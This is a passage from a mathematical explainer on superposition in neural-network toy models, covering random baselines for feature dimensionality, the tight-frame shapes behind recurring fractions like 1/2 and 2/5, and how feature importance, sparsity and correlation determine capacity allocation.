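| 64 | 0.059 | 0.063 | 94% |
| 128 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 89% |
| 256 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 80% |
| 512 | 0.334 | 0.500 | 67% |

At 16 dimensions, random vectors reach about 99% of the limit, so if a trained network's sum is close to 16, training may not have arranged its features at all. At 512 dimensions, random vectors reach only about 67%, so a sum close to 512 is good evidence that training has spread the vectors more evenly than chance would. The random baseline averages about 81% over all 32 widths.

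The difference comes from the number of vectors per dimension. Random gaps and clusters mostly average out with 64 vectors per dimension, but not with two. A result in Shi and colleagues' survey leads to the same conclusion. For n vectors of length 1, the squared dot products between different vectors, counting each pair twice, add up to at least n(n − m)/m, and only tight frames reach this minimum. For random vectors, the sum averages n(n − 1)/m, which is 1.5% above the minimum at 16 dimensions but twice the minimum at 512.

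The baseline also depends on how many features the network represents. If it has dropped all but k of them, only k vectors contribute to the sum, and random directions give about k/(m + k − 1) of the limit. When k equals m, this is about half, so the same sum of 0.95m would be far above chance. With 64 represented features per dimension, it would be slightly below chance. Reports of the sum should therefore include how many vectors have an appreciable length.

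If the lengths vary a lot, it is better to keep them as they are and randomise only the directions. The expected share is then approximately

D_i ≈ ||W_i||² / (||W_i||² + Σ_{j≠i} ||W_j||² / m)

Adding these up gives a baseline for the particular set of lengths in a trained network. Comparing with this baseline is especially important when there are many more learned directions than dimensions in the layer, because even that many random directions come close to the limit.

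Random directions are not the right comparison for the densest data in the sweep, because there the loss itself favours a sum of m. On dense data the toy model behaves much like a linear network. When all features are equally important, the loss of the linear network is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of the n-by-n identity matrix minus W^T W. This equals

(n − m) + Σ_k (1 − λ_k)²

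where the sum runs over the m axes of F. The loss is lowest when every λ_k is 1, which makes F the identity matrix and the sum of the shares exactly m. The network might give m features a dimension each or spread the dimensions over all 1,024 features, and the loss would be the same. Saturation on dense data is therefore what we should expect from a linear network, and it doesn't depend on the ReLU or on any benefit from sparsity.

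Runs with high sparsity and many hidden dimensions are the most informative, because the ReLU matters most on sparse data and random vectors fall well short of the limit in a wide layer. The size of any shortfall also matters in these runs. At 512 dimensions with all features represented, a sum of 0.95m would be about 85% of the way from the sum for random directions to the limit, while a sum of 0.8m would be only about 40% of the way.

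Even a sum well above the random baseline doesn't show that the features form small, regular groups, because one large tight frame with no obvious pattern can also reach the limit. In 16 dimensions, 1,024 random vectors nearly form such a frame, and each vector overlaps almost every other. To tell whether a network has separate groups, we need to check which feature vectors overlap and which are orthogonal.

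## Reading the fractions that recur in toy models

Elhage and colleagues drew some of their trained toy models as graphs to look for separate groups of features. Each graph had a node for each feature and an edge between any two features whose vectors were not orthogonal. The graphs broke up into small pieces such as pairs, triangles and pentagons, and each kind of piece corresponded to its own fraction of a dimension per feature.

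### The experiment with 400 features

The models had n = 400 features and m = 30 hidden dimensions. Within each model, all features were equally important and equally sparse, and only the sparsity changed between models. As long as n is much larger than m, n hardly matters, and doubling m doubles the number of features the model represents.

Elhage and colleagues first plotted the average number of dimensions per represented feature. A represented feature has a squared length of about 1 and a dropped feature about 0, so the sum of the squared lengths, ||W||_F², is roughly the number of represented features. The average is m, the number of dimensions, divided by this sum. It falls as sparsity rises, but stays near 1 over one range of sparsity and near 1/2 over another, wide range. In the second range, the features form antipodal pairs, so 60 features fit into the 30 dimensions.

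"Toy Models of Superposition" plots D_i for every feature in every model. The points cluster on lines at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, 3/8 and, for dropped features, 0.

The average is only a rough guide to these shares, because represented features don't always have length 1. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated the lengths that suit each shape in the limit of extreme sparsity, where every input has exactly one active feature. Features have length 1 in antipodal pairs, 1.17 in a pentagon and 1.32 in a hexagon. A network made only of such pentagons would have an average of 2/(5 × 1.37), or about 0.29, although every feature's share would still be 0.4.

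### Why there is no line at 1

The average stays near 1 on dense data, even though no features cluster at a share of 1. On such data, as in a linear network, the loss is lowest when the frame operator F is the identity matrix. The squared lengths then sum to 30, 1 for each of the 30 dimensions, so the average is 30/30 = 1.

Many different sets of vectors achieve this equally well, from 30 features with one dimension each to 400 features with short vectors and a share of 0.075 each. If the network settles on one of these at random, most shares will lie between about 0.04 and 0.11. Elhage and colleagues give the same reason, that in the dense regime the directions corresponding to single features are no different from any others. They believe there would be a line at 1 if those directions were special.

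An average of 1 therefore shows that the network uses each of its 30 dimensions at full strength, though every feature may still share dimensions with others.

### Deriving the fractions

The other lines follow from the result for tight frames in the previous section, D_i = ||W_i||²/λ. Suppose that q vectors of equal length L form a tight frame in d dimensions. Their squared lengths add up to qL², and a tight frame spreads this total equally over the d dimensions, so λ = qL²/d. Each feature's share is therefore

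D_i = L² / (qL²/d) = d/q

Ivanov and colleagues derive the lines in the plot this way. The last column below shows how many features fit into 30 dimensions if every block has the same shape.

| Shape | Dimensions d | Features q | Share d/q | Features in 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 3 | 4 | 3/4 | 40 |
| Triangle | 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 45 |
| Antipodal pair | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 60 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 5 | 2/5 | 75 |
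| Square antiprism | 3 | 8 | 3/8 | 80 |

We can check the fractions for regular shapes directly. When all the vectors in a shape have the same length, 1/D_i is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between vector i and every vector in the shape, including itself.

In a triangle, each feature's vector is 120° from the other two, with a cosine of −1/2. The squared cosines, including the vector's with itself, sum to 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, so each feature gets 2/3 of a dimension.

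In a tetrahedron, each vector has a cosine of −1/3 with each of the other three. Its squared cosines with all four vectors, including itself, sum to 1 + 3/9 = 4/3, so each feature gets 3/4 of a dimension.

In a pentagon, each vector has two others 72° away and two 144° away. The squared cosines of these angles are about 0.0955 and 0.6545, so the sum is 1 + 0.191 + 1.309 = 2.5 and each feature's share is 1/2.5 = 2/5 of a dimension.

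These shapes are tight frames because of their symmetry. Vale and Waldron prove that a set of points is a tight frame, meaning it covers every direction equally, if a group of rotations and reflections generates it from one point and maps no smaller nonzero subspace to itself. Regular polygons and the Platonic solids satisfy this condition.

A square antiprism does not satisfy it. The shape consists of two parallel squares, one above the other, with one turned by 45°. Every symmetry of the shape keeps the vertical axis in place, so the vertices may cover the vertical direction more or less than the horizontal ones. Put the squares at heights z and −z, with every vertex at distance 1 from the centre. The total squared length along the vertical axis is 8z². The remaining 8(1 − z²) divides equally between the two horizontal axes, which gives 4(1 − z²) for each. The shape is a tight frame only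 if

8z² = 4(1 − z²)

so z² must be 1/3. At any other height the share is

D_i = 1 / (8z⁴ + 4(1 − z²)²)

which is below 3/8. The difference is small for moderate changes in height. For example, z² = 1/4 gives a share of about 0.364 instead of 0.375. A cluster near the 3/8 line is therefore weak evidence about the exact proportions of the shape.

### Shapes that split into blocks

Some well-known solids have no matching fraction in the list. A triangular bipyramid has five vertices in three dimensions: three in a horizontal triangle, one above it and one below. If we apply d/q to the whole solid, each feature should get 3/5, but Elhage and colleagues found points at 2/3 and 1/2 instead of a cluster at 3/5.

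The vectors to the top and bottom vertices are orthogonal to all three vectors in the triangle, so the bipyramid consists of two orthogonal blocks. The triangle's three features share two dimensions, so each gets 2/3. The antipodal pair shares the remaining dimension, so each of its two features gets 1/2. The fractions add up to 2 + 1 = 3, the total number of dimensions.

The five vectors don't form an equal-length tight frame, because their total squared length is 3/2 along each horizontal axis and 2 along the vertical one. If we shortened the vertical pair until its total was also 3/2, the five vectors would form a tight frame, but the shares would still be 2/3 and 1/2. The vectors would no longer have equal lengths, so d/q would still not apply to all five.

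A pentagonal bipyramid works the same way. Five of its features get a share of 2/5 and the other two get 1/2, whereas d/q for the whole solid is 3/7. An octahedron consists of three antipodal pairs at right angles. All six of its features get 1/2, which equals d/q for the whole solid, so you can't tell from the shares that it splits into blocks.

Blocks may also explain why shapes from three-dimensional geometry appear in a network with 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that arrangements in many dimensions are often combinations of blocks of one, two or three dimensions. Features in different blocks never interfere, which limits how many false signals can add up in a single reading.

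### What the formula doesn't explain

The formula d/q gives the fraction for a shape, but it doesn't explain why a network forms that shape. Benedetto and Fickus proved in 2003 that q vectors of equal length can form a tight frame in d dimensions whenever q is at least d, as *Frame potential for finite dimensional Banach spaces* (2018) recounts. Seven vectors in three dimensions can get 3/7 each, and five can get 3/5. Any fraction between 0 and 1 is possible with the right numbers of dimensions and features. So something about the loss or the training must explain why only a few fractions appear in the plot.

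Minimising the total squared overlap, which Benedetto and Fickus called the frame potential, isn't enough to select particular arrangements such as antipodal pairs, because every tight frame of unit vectors reaches the minimum. *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem* (2021) states that the frame potential also has no spurious local minimisers, so if no small movement of the vectors can reduce the total, they already form a tight frame. Training a network to minimise only squared overlap would therefore not favour antipodal pairs over other tight frames for 60 features in 30 dimensions.

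The ReLU removes the false readings that negative overlap causes when only one feature is active. Elhage and colleagues use this to explain why their models avoid positive overlap where possible.

In d dimensions, a set of nonzero vectors with no positive dot products between them can contain at most 2d vectors. To see why, suppose we choose one vector v and subtract from each of the others its component along v. These components all point away from v or are zero, so removing them can't make any dot product positive. At most one of the other vectors becomes zero, because it would have to point exactly opposite to v, and two such vectors would have a positive dot product with each other. Each step therefore removes one dimension and at most two vectors, so d steps remove every dimension and at most 2d vectors.

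In d dimensions, at most 2d nonzero vectors can avoid positive overlap with one another, and reaching 2d requires pairs of opposite vectors, with each pair at right angles to the others. A network with 30 dimensions can therefore represent up to 60 features without positive overlap, and it needs these antipodal pairs to reach 60. This fits the long plateau at 1/2, although the argument considers only inputs with one active feature.

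A longer version of the argument also covers the lines above 1/2. If a block is an equal-length tight frame with no positive overlap, it contains either a single feature or k + 1 features that form a regular simplex in k dimensions. The first three simplexes are the antipodal pair, the triangle and the tetrahedron, which give each feature 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 of a dimension respectively. The lines at 2/5 and 3/8 come from shapes with positive overlap. The argument also allows larger simplexes. The next one has five features in four dimensions and would give 4/5, but Elhage and colleagues do not report a line at that value.

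### The likeness to charges on a sphere

Elhage and colleagues compare the toy model to the Thomson problem, the problem of finding the arrangement of equal electric charges on a sphere that minimises their energy. Four charges form a tetrahedron, five a triangular bipyramid, six an octahedron, seven a pentagonal bipyramid and eight a square antiprism. All of these shapes, or the blocks that make them up, match lines in the plot.

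The comparison comes from the loss on inputs with a single active feature of value 1. If the model represents a fixed number of equally important features with vectors of length 1, and the biases are zero, then the only part of the loss that depends on the arrangement is

Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(W_i · W_j)²

Minimising this sum means spreading points over a sphere. Unlike electric charges, which repel each other at every angle, two features in the toy model add to the sum only if the angle between them is less than 90°.

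Casazza and Fickus (2003), in *Physical laws governing finite tight frames*, give tight frames a physical interpretation modelled on the same law of electric force. Unlike the other two energies, the frame potential is lowest when two vectors are at right angles and equally high for opposite and identical vectors.

Because of these differences, we can't always use the Thomson problem to predict how a toy model will arrange its features. For example, five vectors in three dimensions can avoid positive overlap by forming either a triangular bipyramid or an octahedron with one vertex missing. Both have zero energy in the toy model, but the incomplete octahedron gives four features 1/2 of a dimension each and the fifth a whole dimension. Five electric charges would form the bipyramid. In the toy model, the choice between the two must depend on inputs with several active features, or on how training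 proceeds.

The proportions can differ slightly as well. A direct calculation of the electrical energy for eight charges gives an antiprism with z² of about 0.31, a little flatter than the tight frame. Each feature would get 0.374 of a dimension, which is too close to 3/8 to distinguish on a scatter plot.

### Why the blocks might be small

Scherlis and colleagues offer another reason for the shapes. They suggest that the loss in Elhage and colleagues' model favours small blocks because the vectors in each block can be scaled separately. In their own model, the best squared lengths are already proportional to the shares, as one large tight frame requires. Small blocks therefore bring no benefit, and the features in superposition form one large block.

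Scherlis and colleagues present this as a likely explanation rather than a proof, but the lengths that Chen and colleagues calculated support it. Suppose a network has some features with a share of 1/2 and others with a share of 2/5. In a single tight frame, the squared lengths of the first group would have to be 1.25 times those of the second. But in the extremely sparse limit, the features with the larger share should be shorter, with a best squared length of 1 in an antipodal pair and 1.37 in a pentagon. The network can have those lengths only if the pairs and pentagons are in separate blocks.

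Scherlis and colleagues also trained both models on six features in three dimensions and in five, varying the sparsity and the importance of one feature. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, that feature's share stayed close to 1/2 over a large region of these settings. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, it changed smoothly between 0 and 1 on sparse data. Both models obey the same limit on the sum of the shares, so the plateau at 1/2 must come from the way each model uses its features rather than from the definition of D_i.

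### The shapes that training reaches

A trained network doesn't always end up with the shape that has the lowest loss. Chen and colleagues proved that, in the toy model with two hidden dimensions and extremely sparse data, regular polygons with four to eight vertices are critical points of the loss. The slope at these points is zero in every direction, so training can slow down or stop there. The shares in these polygons are 1/2, 2/5, 1/3, 2/7 and 1/4. Only 1/2 and 2/5 appear among the lines from the 400-feature experiment.

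With six features, ignoring one completely adds 1/18, or about 0.0556, to the loss. A square represents four features perfectly and ignores two, so its loss is 0.111. The pentagon's loss is 0.0687 and the hexagon's is 0.0482. Representing the third and fourth features lowers the loss by the full 0.0556 each, because they add only negative overlap. Once positive overlap is unavoidable, each extra feature helps less. Going from the square to the pentagon lowers the loss by 0.042, and going from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers it by only 0.021. On less sparse data, features are more often active together, and the loss this adds can outweigh these smaller gains.

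Chen and colleagues then compared two ways of finding weights for the six-feature model. In the first, they sampled from the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution that gives more probability to weights that fit the training data well. With fewer than about 600 training examples, most of the samples were pentagons. Between 600 and 700 examples, hexagons became the most common shape. The theory they were testing predicted a change at about 600, because with little data the posterior gives more probability to simpler solutions, even if their loss is higher.

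In the second, Chen and colleagues trained the model by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps based on a few examples at a time. They used 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favor hexagons. Some runs started near a square and others from random samples of the posterior for 100 examples. The loss often stayed level for long periods while the vectors formed a square or a pentagon, then fell suddenly as the shape changed. Several runs went from a square to a pentagon, but they never saw one go from a pentagon to a hexagon. They note that this change may still be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

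A cluster at 2/5 may therefore partly reflect where training got stuck. Elhage and colleagues found that models with two hidden dimensions were much harder to train by gradient descent than models with three. For some of their two-dimensional results, they trained each model several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. It is not clear how often training gets stuck this way in larger models.

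Making the clusters exact also does little to reduce the loss. In the pentagon solution, Chen and colleagues found that the sixth feature can keep a short vector without changing the loss, provided its bias is negative enough. The pentagon features have a bias of −0.28, which cancels any false reading up to 0.28. Since their vectors have length 1.17, a sixth feature with a vector shorter than 0.24 can't cause a false reading in any of them when it is the only active feature. One such vector lowers a pentagon feature's share from 0.4 to no less than 0.393. A hundred such vectors in random directions would lower it to about 0.22, with no effect on the loss in the extremely sparse limit. This may be why the many short vectors in Henighan and colleagues' models remained after training.

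### Different shapes with the same share

A fraction on one of the lines doesn't identify the shape, even when it is exact. For example, four unit vectors in a plane at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° each have a share of 1/2, but no two point in opposite directions. The squared cosines of their angles with the first vector are 1, 1/2, 0 and 1/2, which add up to 2, so the first vector's share is 1/2, and the same holds for the others. In the toy model, this arrangement would work much less well than two antipodal pairs, because the first and second vectors have a dot product of 0.71. Either feature would cause a large false reading in the other, and the ReLU would not remove it.

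In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, six equally important features sharing three dimensions also get half a dimension each if they are sparse enough. But the features typically form one large block, not three antipodal pairs.

A cube and a square antiprism both give eight features a share of 3/8. In fact, we can make the tight antiprism from a cube by turning its top face through 45°. The turn leaves F unchanged, because a square covers every direction in its plane equally however we rotate it. It does change the overlaps between features:

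| Shape | Cosines between one vector and the other seven | Sum of squares, positive overlaps | Sum of squares, negative overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1/3 (three times), −1/3 (three times), −1 (once) | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Tight square antiprism | 1/3 (twice), 0.14 (twice), −1/3 (once), −0.80 (twice) | 0.26 | 1.41 |

The total is the same for both shapes because their shares are equal. The antiprism has less positive overlap, so it causes smaller false readings when one feature is active. Any turn between 0° and 45° would also give a share of 3/8, so the shares can't show which shape causes smaller false readings.

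### Identifying the shape from the Gram matrix

Ivanov and colleagues use the eigenspaces of the Gram matrix M = W^T W to tell such shapes apart. They group the features by the eigenspaces of F, then examine each group's Gram matrix.

The eigenvalues alone are no help here. For any tight frame of q features in d dimensions, M has the eigenvalue λ in d directions and the eigenvalue 0 in the other q − d, so a cube and a tight antiprism of the same size have identical eigenvalues. What differs is the eigenspaces, meaning which lists of coefficients belong to each eigenvalue. A list belongs to the eigenvalue 0 exactly when adding up the feature vectors with those coefficients gives zero. The eigenspace for 0 therefore records all the ways in which the vectors cancel:

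| Directions of the vectors | Share | How the vectors cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 1/2 | W_1 + W_3 = 0 and W_2 + W_4 = 0 |
| 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° | 1/2 | W_1 − √2 W_2 + W_3 = 0 and W_1 − W_3 + √2 W_4 = 0 |
| 0°, 120°, 240° | 2/3 | W_1 + W_2 + W_3 = 0 |
| 0°, 60°, 120° | 2/3 | W_1 − W_2 + W_3 = 0 |

The first two rows have the same eigenvalues, 2 and 0, but only the first contains antipodal pairs.

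The last two rows matter for Ivanov and colleagues' claim that d + 1 features forming a tight frame in d dimensions must form a simplex. For vectors of equal length, this is true only if we ignore their signs. Reversing one vector of a triangle gives the directions 0°, 60° and 120°, which still form a tight frame. The reversed vector has positive overlap with both others, so the toy model would treat the two arrangements very differently.

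The eigenspace test does separate these cases. It identifies a group as a simplex if its vectors cancel only when their coefficients are all equal, and if every list of coefficients that sums to zero has the same positive eigenvalue. The triangle passes, and the version with a reversed vector fails.

For other shapes, Ivanov and colleagues use association schemes, a tool from algebra that sorts pairs of points into classes by how they are related. In a cube, for example, two different corners can share an edge, lie diagonally across a face or be opposite each other. Each scheme has its own set of subspaces, which the test compares with the eigenspaces of M. For a small block, listing the cosines in one row of the Gram matrix is often enough, as in the comparison of the cube and the antiprism.

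The method works best when every feature vector lies in a single eigenspace of F, a condition that held less accurately in the sparsest of the 3,200 models. When several blocks have the same eigenvalue, software that calculates eigenvectors may mix them. For two antipodal pairs, it may return any mixture of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), which may not look like a pair. Testing a suspected shape directly is easier. If M multiplied by (1, 0, 1, 0) gives zero, then W_1 and W_3 cancel and form an antipodal pair.

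## Explaining why one feature gets a larger share than another

In the 400-feature experiment, all features had the same importance and sparsity, so any difference in their shares could not come from the features themselves. Real features differ in how much they matter, how often they are active and which other features they appear with. Scherlis and colleagues explain unequal shares by treating the layer's dimensions as a limited resource that training divides among the features.

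### Dividing a limited budget

Each capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities add up to at most m. Scherlis and colleagues write the loss as a function of the capacities and the other properties of the weights, such as the lengths of the vectors. For any given set of capacities, they choose the rest of the weights to make the loss as low as possible. The loss then depends only on how the features share the m dimensions.

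A feature's marginal benefit is the rate at which the loss falls as the feature's capacity grows. If feature i has a higher marginal benefit than feature j, moving a little capacity from j to i lowers the loss. At the best division of capacity, all features with a capacity strictly between 0 and 1 must therefore have the same marginal benefit.

This common value is a threshold for the remaining features. A feature with a whole dimension can have a marginal benefit above the threshold, because it can't receive more capacity. A feature with no capacity can have a marginal benefit below the threshold, because even a small first amount of capacity would be more useful for another feature.

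The argument assumes only that extra capacity never raises the loss and that every allowed division of capacity has a weight matrix that produces it. It doesn't depend on the formula for capacity.

Whether features share dimensions depends on how the marginal benefit changes as a feature's capacity grows. If the marginal benefit falls, the first part of a dimension is worth more than the last, so splitting a dimension between two identical features is better than giving it all to one. If the marginal benefit rises, the best division gives some features a whole dimension and the others nothing.

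Identical features can get different shares. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the ReLU toy model with every feature equally important. Depending on the data and the number of hidden dimensions, the solution with the lowest loss can give some features vectors of zero or near-zero length.

### A model with an exact solution

To calculate actual shares, Scherlis and colleagues use a network whose neurons square their inputs. The network has to learn the function

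y = Σ_i v_i x_i²

where v_i is the importance of feature i. Each of the m neurons computes a weighted sum of the features and squares it. The network then adds up the results and a bias to give a single number. The ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, has to restore every feature separately.

Importance also means something different in the two models. In the ReLU model, I_i multiplies the squared error on feature i. In the quadratic model, v_i is a coefficient in the target, and the loss from dropping feature i grows as v_i². Doubling v_i is therefore comparable to multiplying I_i by four.

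The features are independent and have the same distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their kurtosis, k, is the average of x_i⁴. It is high when a feature is usually close to zero but occasionally very large. With the best bias, the expected loss is

L = (k − 1) Σ_i (||W_i||² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²

The first sum measures the network's error in reproducing the terms v_i x_i². The second measures the error from overlaps between features, which add products such as x_1 x_2 that the target doesn't contain. The factor k − 1 is the variance of x_i², while the variance of x_i x_j is always 1. As the kurtosis k rises, dropping a feature therefore adds more to the loss relative to letting it overlap with others.

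A feature's length and share determine its total squared overlap, as shown earlier. Writing s_i for the squared length ||W_i||² and C_i for the capacity, we can replace the second sum:

L = (k − 1) Σ_i (s_i − v_i)² + 2 Σ_i s_i² (1/C_i − 1)

All the interference now enters through the capacities of individual features, so we don't need to know which features overlap. The marginal benefit of capacity for feature i is 2(s_i/C_i)². This must be the same for all features that share dimensions, so s_i/C_i must be too. Their squared lengths are therefore proportional to their shares, as in a single tight frame.

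For a given capacity, the best squared length is

s_i = (k − 1) v_i / (k − 3 + 2/C_i)

Substituting this into the marginal benefit gives

2 [(k − 1) v_i / (2 + (k − 3) C_i)]²

If k is above 3, the denominator grows with C_i, so the marginal benefit falls and it can be optimal to give features fractions of a dimension. If k is below 3, the marginal benefit rises, and the m most important features get one dimension each.

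When k is exactly 3, the marginal benefit is constant. If the features are also equally important, any way of dividing all m dimensions among them gives the same loss. The linear network on dense data had the same property, because the quadratic model's loss is exactly twice that network's loss when k = 3 and every v_i equals 1.

Scherlis and colleagues also calculate the kurtosis of sparse features that are zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform on an interval centred on zero. It is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, only when p is below 0.6. These features can therefore share dimensions only if they are active less than 60% of the time. Shi and colleagues caution against applying the threshold of 3 to other models, because it depends on the objective and on the features being independent and centred on zero.

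### Six features in three dimensions

Suppose six of these sparse features share three dimensions and each is active 20% of the time, which gives a kurtosis of 9. Five of them have importance 1 and the first has importance V. As long as all six have fractional shares, the capacity of the first is

C_1 = ((k − 3)m + 2n)V / ((k − 3)(n − 1 + V)) − 2/(k − 3)

With n = 6, m = 3 and k = 9, this becomes

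C_1 = 5V/(5 + V) − 1/3

The other five divide the rest of the three dimensions equally:

| Importance V of the first feature | Share of the first feature | Share of each other feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 or less | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 1.82 or more | 1 | 0.40 |

A feature's share depends strongly on its importance. Raising the first feature's importance by 50% increases its share from half a dimension to about four fifths, and raising it by 82% gives it a whole dimension. The loss from dropping a feature grows as V², so the first feature gets a whole dimension once dropping it adds about 3.3 times as much loss as dropping any other feature. It gets nothing once dropping it adds only about an eighth as much.

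The row for V = 1.5 is consistent with the budget argument. The best squared lengths are about 1.42 for the first feature and 0.76 for each of the others. Dividing these by the shares of 0.82 and 0.44 gives about 1.73 in both cases, so the marginal benefits are equal. Both squared lengths are below the target coefficients of 1.5 and 1 because the harm from added interference would outweigh the benefit of longer vectors.

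The range of importance over which the first feature shares dimensions gets wider as the features become sparser:

| Activation probability | Kurtosis | No share up to V of about | Whole dimension from V of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.69 | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.36 | 1.82 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 0.02 | 90 | 0.04 | 2.42 |

In the first row, the feature goes straight from nothing to a whole dimension as V passes 1. On extremely sparse data, the fractional shares become proportional to the importances, and the first feature reaches a whole dimension at V = 2.5. Above that value, it has a whole dimension at any sparsity. Scherlis and colleagues trained networks over a range of importances and sparsities, and the shares followed the same pattern as the formula.

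### Why shares stick at one half in the ReLU model

The ReLU model divides its dimensions differently. For two features and one hidden dimension, Elhage and colleagues compared three solutions: keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both as an antipodal pair with the vectors 1 and −1. The second feature gets 0, 1 or 1/2 of the dimension, respectively.

To calculate the losses, suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I. As in the toy model, each is active with probability p and otherwise zero. If the network drops the second feature and always outputs that feature's average, the loss is I times the feature's variance, or I(p/3 − p²/4). The antipodal pair makes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6, so the loss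 is p²(1 + I)/6.

The pair is better than dropping the second feature when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I), and better than dropping the first when p is below 4/(5 + 2I). If both features are active 10% of the time, the second gets nothing when its importance is below about 0.06, exactly half a dimension when its importance is between about 0.06 and 17.5, and a whole dimension when its importance is above 17.5.

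The formula for the quadratic model gives a very different result for two features with the same activation probability:

| Loss from dropping the second feature, relative to the first | Share in the ReLU model | Share in the quadratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The difference arises because an antipodal pair in the ReLU model makes no errors when only one feature is active. Importance only sets how much an error counts, so it has no effect on those inputs. In the quadratic model, opposite vectors interfere as much as identical ones, so there is always some error, which the model can shift from the more important feature to the less important one.

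Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with two features in one dimension, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10. The trained networks switched abruptly between the solutions, as the calculated losses predict. Similar jumps occurred with three features in two dimensions, where the third feature could be dropped, form an antipodal pair with one of the others, or have its own dimension while the other two shared one as an antipodal pair.

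Shi and colleagues report an exact calculation by Tom McGrath that gives another solution for the same model without biases, trained on dense data. When both features are important, their vectors can point in the same direction with lengths of about 0.71. Each feature still has a share of one half, but the network has merged them and doesn't distinguish between them.

Scherlis and colleagues tested both models in their six-feature experiments with three activation functions: squaring, ReLU and GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Their own model gave the same general pattern with all three, so a ReLU isn't enough to produce the plateau at one half. The task matters too, because antipodal pairs work so well only when the network has to restore each feature separately and can set negative readings to zero.

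With six features in three dimensions, the ReLU model kept features in superposition even when they were orders of magnitude more important than the others, but it didn't do this with six features in five dimensions. The two-feature calculation shows how such extreme cases can arise. If both features are active only 1% of the time, the second keeps a share of one half until it is almost 200 times as important as the first.

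In the ReLU model, we can therefore infer little about a feature's importance from a share of one half. In the quadratic model, we can work out the relative importances of features from their shares if we know the kurtosis.

### One feature rarer than the others

How often a feature is active affects its share much as importance does, because a rare feature contributes to the loss on fewer inputs. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes toy models with 1,000 features, in which the activation probability of the i-th most frequent feature was proportional to 1/i. With 10 to 100 hidden dimensions, the models tended to represent the more frequent features.

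Elhage and colleagues isolated the effect by placing five features in two dimensions and changing the sparsity of one. When all five were active 5% of the time, their vectors formed a regular pentagon. As one feature became more frequent, the other vectors moved away from its vector, and as it became rarer, they moved closer.

These movements may be hard to see in the shares. Suppose all the vectors have length 1 and the two neighbours of the more frequent feature move from 72° to 80° away from it. Their dot products with it fall from 0.31 to 0.17, which nearly halves the positive interference. But the more frequent feature's share rises only from 0.40 to 0.42, because most of the squared overlap comes from the two vectors on the far side of the pentagon.

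Once the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly to two antipodal pairs, and the rare feature's vector went to zero. The other four features then got half a dimension each, up from about two fifths. Elhage and colleagues confirmed that the loss curves of the two solutions cross at this point. Training often got stuck in the worse solution, so near the crossing a rare feature's share can depend on where training started.

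### Features that appear together or never do

An antipodal pair causes errors only when both of its features are active, so a network can reduce its loss by pairing features that are rarely active together.

Elhage and colleagues tested this with four features in two dimensions. In one experiment, the features came in two pairs, and both features in a pair were always active or inactive together. The models placed the features in each pair at right angles. In another, the two features in a pair were never active together, and the models placed them in opposite directions.

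If the four vectors form a cross with arms of equal length, each feature has a share of one half in both experiments. The shares don't show which features the network has paired, although the pairing determines how often interference causes errors.

A larger model represented two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, and the feature vectors within each set were nearly orthogonal. Ten orthogonal vectors of length 1 cover every direction in ten dimensions equally, so two such sets give every feature a share of one half, however we rotate one set relative to the other. Yet when only one set is active, its features don't interfere with each other.

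When there was too little room to place correlated features at right angles, the models put them side by side. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions and features active at most 5% of the time, the six feature vectors formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became more frequent, the two vectors within each pair merged, one pair after another, and all three pairs had merged by an activation probability of about 0.25. The network then represented only the sum of the two features in each pair.

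Features can merge into the same direction without changing their shares. Each of the six features in a regular hexagon gets 2/6, or one third, of a dimension. If they merge in pairs into the three directions of a triangle, each direction gets two thirds of a dimension, split equally between its two features. Each feature still gets one third, but the network can no longer distinguish the two features in a pair.

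### Clusters and circles

Prieto and colleagues studied richer correlations, in which many other features help predict each feature. In one test, 12 binary features stood for the months, and neighbouring months were more likely to be active together. They trained a ReLU network with a tied readout, varying the number of hidden dimensions.

With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the months according to their circular correlations, so neighbouring months had similar vectors. With six to ten dimensions, it formed antipodal pairs instead, and with 12, each month had its own dimension. If the vectors have equal length, each month's share is 1/6 on a circle in two dimensions and 1/2 when the 12 months form six antipodal pairs.

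The best solution for a linear network keeps the m directions along which the data vary most, and the circular arrangement is close to this solution. For the best solution, the Gram matrix M = W^T W is a projection, so M² = M. The formula D_i = (M_ii)²/(M²)_ii then reduces to M_ii, which is the squared length of the feature's vector, and the shares add up to exactly m.

In this solution, the share also has a direct meaning. The tied readout multiplies a feature's own value by ||W_i||², which here equals D_i. If the data vary along no more than m directions, the overlaps with other features supply the remaining fraction, 1 − D_i, and the reading is exact. A feature with a share of 1/6 gets one sixth of its reading from its own value and five sixths from the features correlated with it. (These values are differences from each feature's average, which the bias restores.)

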